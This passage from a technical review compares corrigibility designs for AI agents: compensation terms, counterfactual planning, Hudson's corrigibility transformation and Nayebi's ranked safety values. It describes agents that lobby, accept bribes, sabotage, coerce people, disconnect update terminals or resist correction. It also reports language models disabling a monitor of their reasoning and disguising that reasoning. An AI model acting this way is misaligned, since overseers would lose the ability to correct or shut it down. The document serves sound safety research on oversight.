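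Putting the function inside the world also lets other things in the world detect it. Holtman found that the agent could use this to raise its compensation by building a device that detects an agent holding only the post-press goal and sabotages its production. The device never affects the real agent, which holds the complete reward function, but it reduces the production of the imaginary agent whose score is deducted. If sabotage lowers the imaginary agent's score on v from 4 to 1, the real agent gets 4 + 10 − 1 = 13. In the simulations, the agent built the device and also lobbied for an earlier press.

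Holtman removed this incentive by changing the imaginary agents so that they hold the same complete function as the real agent but act on only one of its goals. No device can therefore tell the real and imaginary agents apart by their functions.

### Bribes and threats

The proofs also assume that an action preserving the reward function is always among the agent's best options. Holtman invented two creatures to show what happens when that assumption fails. The Unstoppable Weasel chews the wiring in the agent's computer and scrambles the reward function, and no design can prevent this. The Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers the agent new petrol cars if it deletes its compensation term.

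With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refused 4 cars to give up its compensation rule but accepted 6, and then lobbied to postpone the button press. It judged the offers by the objective it had at the time. Without compensation, its later self would give up one petrol car each time it lobbied, so the offer had to make up for those cars.

Agents with more lobbying power manipulated people even before they took the bribe. At a lobbying power of 1.5, the agent spent the first two steps lobbying for an earlier press, accepted the bribe at step 3, and had the button pressed immediately afterwards, so its later self had no time to waste cars on lobbying. Holtman finds it encouraging that an agent that expects to lose its reward function tries to limit the damage as judged by that function. But this agent did so by lobbying, which the compensation was meant to prevent.

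To make the agent harder to bribe, Holtman subtracted 10,000 points whenever its reward function changed from one step to the next. The agent then refused a bribe of 5,004 cars but accepted one of 5,006. A petrol car is worth 2 points, so 5,000 cars exactly offset the penalty, and the rest of the required bribe is the same as before.

A penalty this large might lead the agent to build elaborate defences against very unlikely dangers, such as a giant meteorite hitting its computer. It also makes the agent easy to threaten. If somebody demands 2 cars, worth 4 points, the agent will hand them over if it thinks there is more than one chance in 2,500 that that person would otherwise alter its function. The penalty also applies to changes made by the designers, so if they wanted to correct the compensation formula, the agent would give up almost 10,000 points to stop them.

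Soares and colleagues object to penalties because the unwanted motive remains and the agent looks for loopholes. Holtman gave much the same reason for not penalising manipulation. This objection is weaker here, because the agent already has a reason to keep its function and the penalty mostly adds to that reason. But a bribe does give the agent a motive to change its function. The penalty applies only to the agent's own function, so the agent could avoid it by building a second agent without compensation, if the briber would pay for that instead.

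### Partial compensation

The incentive to preserve the reward function covers the agent's later selves but not the separate sub-agents that it builds. That is why the compensated car factory didn't care whether it could stop its second petrol line. An unstoppable line lowers the score of the real agent after the press and that of the imaginary agent by the same amount, so the loss cancels, just as it does for ruined equipment. (Hudson, whose design works without compensation terms, proposes an extension to cover newly created agents.)

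A short calculation shows why the agent chose the stoppable line when it received only 90% of the compensation term. The agent's total is the points it earns plus 0.9 times the compensation, which equals

0.9 × (score with full compensation) + 0.1 × (score without compensation).

A fully compensated agent doesn't care which line it builds, so the uncompensated part of the score determines its choice. That part gives the agent all the motives that compensation was supposed to remove, at a tenth of their strength. In the running example, the agent expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 instead of 10 if its goal changes, so it would give up almost 0.6 points to prevent the change. If v were worth 25, it would expect 11.5 and would give up almost 1.5 points to cause the change.

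In Holtman's simulation, the agent with 90% compensation lobbied in two steps. The uncompensated agent lobbied in every step before the press except the last one and the one in which it built the line. Partial compensation restored only some of the foresight. The uncompensated agent sent the stop signal to the second line just before the press. The agent with 90% compensation sent it afterwards, and since the signal takes a step to arrive, the line built 10 more unwanted cars.

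The repair by Armstrong and O'Rourke reduces only the deduction, and it adds a fraction of each new goal's value at every change, even if the goal lasts only a moment and the agent earns almost nothing from it. With partial compensation, the extra part of the score depends on the points the agent actually earns, so it doesn't grow merely because the designers change the goal more often.

### Compensating for a change of rule

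If designers want to replace the rule itself, they could try to compensate the agent for that too. An outer objective, like a goal, assigns a score to every history, so two outer objectives can replace u and v in the usual formula. In this case, the value of an objective is the score the agent expects on it if the rule never changes again, though goals may still change.

For the paperclip agent, the faulty objective is worth 13 and the repaired one 15, so the compensation for the repair is 13 − 15 = −2. The agent expects 15 − 2 = 13 with the repaired rule, the same as without it, and so has no reason to stop its designers from making the repair. Armstrong's extra term for changes of estimator compensates in the same way for changes to that one part of the rule.

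Call the rule for goal changes the level 1 rule, and the rule for changes to that rule the level 2 rule. The designers can also make mistakes at level 2. If they forget the deduction, the agent receives +13 for the repair and expects 15 + 13 = 28. It would then give up almost 15 points to have its rule replaced, and it would resist anybody who tried to correct level 2 first. To make it accept that correction, the designers need a level 3 rule, which may also contain mistakes and so needs a level 4 rule. The regress ends at the last change when only goals change, but here it continues because the designers might want to replace each new rule too.

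#### A fixed top level

Designers can stop adding levels at some point and accept that the agent will defend the top one. Holtman stops at level 1, with a container function short enough to write on one line. A mistake there can affect every change of goal, perhaps a thousand times. If the designers add level 2 and keep that fixed instead, a mistake in it matters only when somebody replaces the level 1 rule, perhaps ten times. The agent then has less to gain from the mistake, unless it can provoke extra replacements.

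The agent guards whatever the designers put into the fixed part, so the designers can't easily correct that part later. Holtman uses this guarding to protect the button. In one suggested design, a process inside the agent's computer checks for regular messages that permit the agent to keep its present goal. An operations centre signs the messages with a private key that the agent doesn't know, and if the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press. The agent tries to preserve the checking process, whereas it might take apart a physical button for its materials. But if the designers later wanted to move the operations centre or change the form of the signature, they would be altering something the agent guards. They could avoid this by letting an authorised upload change those details, but then the agent would no longer guard them.

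A fixed top level doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep accepting updates. After an upload, the agent acts as though the new goal were permanent, and if that goal itself gives it a reason to disable the terminal, compensation doesn't cancel that reason. Suppose somebody uploads a goal that gives 5 points per paperclip and, by mistake, 1 point for every step in which the terminal is silent. The agent will disconnect the terminal if it gains more points than it loses by doing so, and then no more updates can arrive, even though the container function is still intact.

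#### A rule that applies to itself

Alternatively, a single rule can cover every authorised change, including changes to the rule itself. The agent always receives the value of the old objective minus the value of the new one. Both values are calculated as if the rule won't change again, so the calculation never uses the part of the rule that covers its own replacement, and the regress doesn't start. The scores of all the objectives that anyone could upload must still have a common bound.

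The compensation rule doesn't make mistakes permanent, but a single update can remove it. Suppose authorised people upload the goal u without any compensation rule, either by accident or because an intruder has persuaded them to. An agent with that objective could block the next signal by giving up 1 point, so the objective is worth 9. The compensation is 10 − 9 = +1, so the agent expects 10 with or without the upload and doesn't object. Afterwards it has the same reasons to resist as an ordinary maximiser, and it will block the signal when the designers try to change its goal to v.

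Compensation also fails for an agent that adds up the points it receives if an update tells it to restart the count from zero. The compensation would go into the running total that the update erases, so no amount would be enough. If the new goal is worth 4 and the old one 10, the agent expects 4 however much compensation the designers give it, and it will resist the update. An agent that scores the future by its present objective avoids this problem, because the compensation still counts in that objective.

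Designers could require every new objective to include the rule and to keep the running total. But the agent could not then accept any update that removed these requirements, so they would form a fixed top level, although a smaller one.

Holtman warns of a similar danger in agents that learn from human feedback and let it overrule earlier instructions. Such an agent has a motive to manipulate people into amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score. This could end in a catastrophic departure from human values, and Holtman considers the risk greatest when amendments can change the agent's willingness to accept further amendments. As a safeguard, Holtman suggests adding a compensated emergency stop, in a separate layer, that can halt the agent if this happens. The stop works only if no amendment can alter the rule behind it, so here too the designers have to get one rule right from the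 start.

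## Designs that accept repeated updates without compensation terms

Compensation makes an agent act as though its current goal were permanent, as Holtman proved for the input terminal. Designers can also build that behaviour in directly. An agent built this way needs no compensation terms or running total, and it never has to put a value on a goal it has given up.

### Learning through repeated interruptions

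In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied how agents can accept repeated human interruptions without compensation terms. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a trip outdoors and 6 for staying inside, but people interrupt half of its trips, and those trips earn nothing. A robot that rates each option by its average earnings will rate a trip at 5 and stay inside. A robot that uses Q-learning will still rate the trip at 10 after a hundred interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that SARSA becomes so after a small modification.

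But an interruption is temporary and leaves the agent's goal unchanged. Hudson also points out that the approach specifies how the agent should behave, not what it should want, and that the modelled world has to leave out the agent and the shutdown signals.

### Planning as though the terminal had gone quiet

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) extends the idea to goal changes. A counterfactual planner learns a model of the world, deliberately alters it, finds the best plan in the altered model and takes that plan's first action in the real world. At the next time step, it starts again from what it now observes.

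Holtman compares two agents that receive their goals through an input terminal. One of them, the factual planner, predicts everything as well as it can, including what the terminal will send, and scores each future step by the goal it expects to have then. In Holtman's example, it can either make 10 paperclips or upload a function that gives 10^10000 points per step, and it chooses the upload. It would fight people for control of the terminal if it had a 1% chance of winning.

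The counterfactual planner makes the same predictions about the rest of the world, but in its model the goal now on the terminal scores every future step. Uploading the huge function therefore gains the agent nothing, because its score would still depend on the number of paperclips. So the agent makes the 10 paperclips.

In one example, an agent can make 5 paperclips, 4 staples or 3 thumbtacks per step. An upload changes its goal after step 1, and another changes it again after step 2.

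| Step | Goal on the terminal | Points the factual planner expects from here on | Points the counterfactual planner expects from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paperclips | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 15 |
| 2 | Staples | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 |
| 3 | Thumbtacks | 3 | 3 |

The factual planner would get 15 if nobody could reach the terminal, so it would give up almost 3 paperclips in step 1 to disconnect it. The counterfactual planner already expects 15. That expectation is wrong, because its prospects drop by 2 points at the first upload (from 10 to 8) and by 1 at the second (from 4 to 3). Compensation terms of +2 and +1 would cover these drops exactly, but the planner doesn't need them because its plans never include a drop. A hundredth upload works like the first, since the calculation uses nothing from earlier uploads.

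According to Holtman, this agent behaves exactly like the compensated agent with the terminal, so it has the same faults. It upgrades machinery it is about to abandon, neglects machinery it is about to need, and may still lobby if the people in its model would attack a factory that ignores their uploads. Holtman prefers the new construction because its safety is easier to see. In a diagram of the altered model, no path runs from the agent's actions through later terminal signals to its score, whereas the compensated version needed dense proofs.

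Errors in the agent's estimates affect the two designs differently. A compensated agent has to estimate the value of both the old goal and the new one, and small biases in these estimates can add up over many changes. The counterfactual planner only has to rank its own actions under one goal. An error that raises the value of every action equally doesn't change the ranking, and no error carries over to the next goal. The planner also has one less reason to corrupt its own estimator, because it has no compensation to inflate. The goals don't need a common bound, because the planner needs a finite value only for its current goal.

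Holtman's construction fits agents that plan with an explicit model. Such an agent still has to learn how the world responds to its actions. An agent that learns by trial and error could in theory acquire the same behaviour from suitable rewards, but Holtman warns that training it might take impractically long.

#### Why the planner doesn't guard its own design

Holtman's earlier agent with a shutdown button had a reason to protect the main parts of its safety layer, because its model included its own reward function. The counterfactual planner's model doesn't have to include the program that chooses its actions. If the model includes the agent's computer, it represents it mostly as a set of parts, and the agent might damage those parts while trying to feed itself false sensor readings.

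Holtman's remedies are mostly additions to the reward function. One caps the reward per step, at 5,000 paperclips for example, so that the agent can't gain more than a known amount B over its lifetime by faking the sensor readings. Another puts alarm sensors around the computer and subtracts 200 × B if they go off. On average, a plan to tamper that has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm gains at most 0.99 × B and loses 2 × B. The right cap may change as production improves, so Holtman suggests letting people update it through an input terminal. If the designers write these terms into the uploaded goal, every later upload has to repeat them.

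The planner may also want the terminal for scrap metal, so Holtman would place it far from the factory and supply cheaper metal nearby. Coercion is a harder case. An agent may find that threatening people gets more paperclips made, and that the threat works better if it first blocks their access to the stop button. Ignoring future button presses doesn't remove this motive, which comes from how people would respond to the threat. Holtman also considers it an unsolved problem to stop every sub-agent that such a planner might build.

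### Scoring actions as though the agent refused updates

Hudson objects that Holtman's compensated design has a limitation similar to that of Orseau and Armstrong's design. Hudson's own design, revised in August 2026, is meant to work for agents that know they exist, including agents that learn without an explicit model of the world. It starts by giving the agent the ability to refuse updates, which seems counterintuitive.

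Each action now has two parts: what the agent does, and whether it accepts any update that arrives meanwhile. Refusing is free, so an agent with an ordinary goal would never pay to stop people from sending updates. It would simply refuse them. The transformation then replaces the ordinary goal, say u, with a new one that pays

(predicted score on u if the agent does this and refuses updates) + δ if it accepts updates,

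where δ is a small bonus. The prediction assumes that the agent will go on pursuing u and refusing updates afterwards. The agent cares only about this immediate reward and gives no weight to later ones. The table applies the rule to the first step of the paperclip example, with δ = 1. Cutting the wire that carries the updates takes up 2 paperclips' worth of effort.

| What the agent does in step 1 | Score on u | Reward after the transformation |
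|---|---|---|
| Makes 5 paperclips, refuses updates | 15 | 15 |
| Makes 5 paperclips, accepts updates | 5 | 16 |
| Makes 3 and cuts the wire, refuses updates | 13 | 13 |
| Makes 3 and cuts the wire, accepts updates | 13 | 14 |

An agent pursuing u would choose the option in the first row. The transformed agent chooses the second, so it does the same work but accepts the change. The bonus doesn't depend on whether an update arrives, so the agent has no reason to invite one. This is an advantage over compensating the agent for each permitted change.

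Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for every goal that doesn't value its own preservation, in the sense that guaranteeing the goal's survival would never change the agent's best actions. This is because the reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused updates, which is the same whether or not updates can go through. Until the first update signal, the agent also does as well on the original goal as an agent pursuing it directly. This result assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has. The wire supplier who gave discounts to committed paperclip makers violates this assumption, although Hudson expects people on the whole to cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts correction. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better on the original goal when updates never take effect.

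As with Holtman's button, the agent avoids interfering with the update channel only if interfering takes some effort, so Hudson recommends ensuring that it takes at least a little.

#### After the first update

The agent receives the whole reward for an action as soon as it chooses that action, so it carries nothing from one goal to the next. At every update, it scores its options in the same way under the latest goal. But an update replaces the whole transformed goal, so designers have to send each new goal in transformed form. If they send a plain goal by mistake even once, the agent will accept it and then refuse every later update, which it can do without effort because the designers built in the option to refuse.

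The design also depends on predicting what happens when the agent refuses an update, which it rarely does. If no update is sent, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the agent can learn about either from the other. When an update is sent, the agent can learn the results of refusing only by sometimes refusing. Hudson suggests that, even when the agent chooses to accept, an update should go through only with some probability, which decreases during training. Designers who change the goal a hundred times would need good predictions for every new goal. Prediction errors lead to poor choices of action, but they don't give the agent a motive to refuse, because the bonus for accepting stays the same.

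#### New agents and self-modification

Hudson extends the design to agents that the first agent creates. The agent's option to refuse now also covers updates to its creations, which removes its reason for preferring creations that resist. The agent also loses points for any action that creates an agent without the same property, and this penalty is larger than the whole range of predicted scores. If scores could run from 0 to 15, a penalty of 16 would outweigh any gain from a disobedient helper. Hudson's proof takes the list of such actions as given. He leaves a full definition for later and suggests that, for now, designers could count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

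An agent might also mistakenly learn to want the reward itself, and try to change its goal or the way people evaluate it. The transformation gives the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, so any change comes too late to affect that reward. Hudson proves that even such an agent gains nothing from changing its goal.

The agent defends its goal against changes that arrive by other routes, because the option to refuse doesn't cover them and they lower the predicted score. But it seems to have no reason to keep the transformation. The prediction already assumes that it will pursue u and refuse updates from the next step on, which is exactly what an agent with the plain goal u would do. If deleting the transformation freed memory worth 0.01 points, deleting it would score 15.01, compared with 15 for keeping it. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same weakness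 in compensation. Designers could fix it by counting the deletion as the creation of a disobedient agent.

#### What the experiments tested

In Hudson's first experiment, a small neural network moves across a grid to a target worth 32 points. On the way it has to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile stands for the designers' official channel and the other for an unofficial one, and the agent can reach a separate button to disable each. The right behaviour is to disable the unofficial tile and accept a shutdown from the official one. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. These are the results when both tiles were active.

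| Agent | Accepted the official shutdown | Reached the target | Disabled the official tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6% | 88% | 11% |
| Earns 128 points for accepting | 9% | 86% | 11% |
| Cannot refuse | 0% | 48% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 11% | 3% |

The agent that couldn't refuse often went out of its way to disable the tile, so banning refusal isn't enough. The agent in the second row could get four times as much reward by shutting down as by reaching the target, yet it almost never shut down, which suggests that 1,024 rounds of training were too few for it to learn which choice gave the most reward. The transformed agent's task was easier to learn because it received its bonus of 8 points for being willing to shut down, whether or not a signal came.

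In the second experiment, the agent earns a point for every piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents rejected about 95%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents.

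Hudson then tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, using only instructions. Each model had to pass 64 sets of coding tests that it could pass only by cheating. A monitor read its reasoning and would shut it down if it planned to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. With a version of the transformed goal in their instructions, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

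This is weak evidence for the transformation. The new instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to work more robustly than instructions, but the experiment didn't include such training.

None of the experiments includes a second update, so the support for chains of changes comes only from the proofs. A shutdown ends the run, and the fruit-picker's update hands control to a fixed policy.

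### Ranking obedience above the task

In a conference talk, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) criticises utility indifference because an indifferent agent won't preserve its shutdown behaviour in its successors and has a motive to "manage the news" by committing itself to press the button when things go badly. Soares and colleagues had already found the first problem. The second applies to the version they tested with the coin, but not to Armstrong's version, where the comparison is with a press that failed.

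The underlying paper, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't try to make the agent neutral. It makes obedience worth more than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five parts, in this order of weight:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
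2. Switch access: a loss if the agent changes the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a loss for changing how well various other aims could be achieved.
5. The task: between −B and +B.

If B is 1 and any breach of caution loses a full point, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval then loses 14 points of deference. In return, the agent could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task, a total of 13. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids side effects and only then pursues the task.

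Nayebi also argues that no single reward stream can make an agent corrigible in every environment, because the agent might have an action that replaces all its later rewards with a huge constant. An agent that judges the future by its present objective wouldn't want that action. Nayebi's agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum, but the proof for several rounds rules out such an action by assuming that this number stays within fixed limits.

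#### What the guarantee for many rounds covers

In the longer version of the game, the assistant proposes an action in each round, and a person either approves it or switches the assistant off. The assistant can also create sub-agents, which inherit the five parts by definition. The task never changes and switching off is final, so the game contains at most one correction, and the guarantee doesn't directly cover a second goal.

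The conditions on the weights involve the task only through B, so designers could install a new task between rounds without recalculating anything, if it stayed within the same limits. But the agent could still try to persuade them not to change the task. Among the truthful messages that pass the caution test, it picks the one that best serves its current task, which could be a carefully chosen set of true reasons for keeping that task. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information and relies on the caution part to prevent harm from this, but does not consider changes of task.

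Even for a fixed task, the guarantee weakens quickly over rounds. The agent earns deference points every round until somebody switches it off, so it could gain by disobeying once to earn more later. Nayebi prevents this by requiring the agent to discount later rewards heavily. If a breach of caution loses a full point, Nayebi limits the discount factor to one third. But this figure comes from raising one weight at a time. The weights have to stay in order and all of them add to the later rewards, which lowers the limit to one eleventh. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards but doesn't work out whether the required margins would still hold.

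If the agent learns the five parts perfectly and plans perfectly, it never fails, however many rounds there are. Otherwise, the bound on its chance of failure grows each round by a factor of at least 11 (1 divided by the discount factor). Over ten rounds, this multiplies the errors by about 2.6 billion, so they would have to be minute for the bound to stay below 100% and guarantee anything. Nayebi also bounds a gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1, assuming none of these failures happens. Over 100 rounds, the chance that the loss exceeds 0.9 is at most exp(−0.81/200), or 99.6%, which rules out almost nothing.

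The agent's designers keep the five parts intact by building them in and copying them into every sub-agent, and the proofs don't rely on the agent wanting to protect them. Nayebi proves that if an attacker overwrites the parts, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure could also decide whether any computer program ever stops, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so the 2026 talk recommends repeated audits. An audit covers only the agent tested, so designers would have to repeat it each time they change the agent's task.
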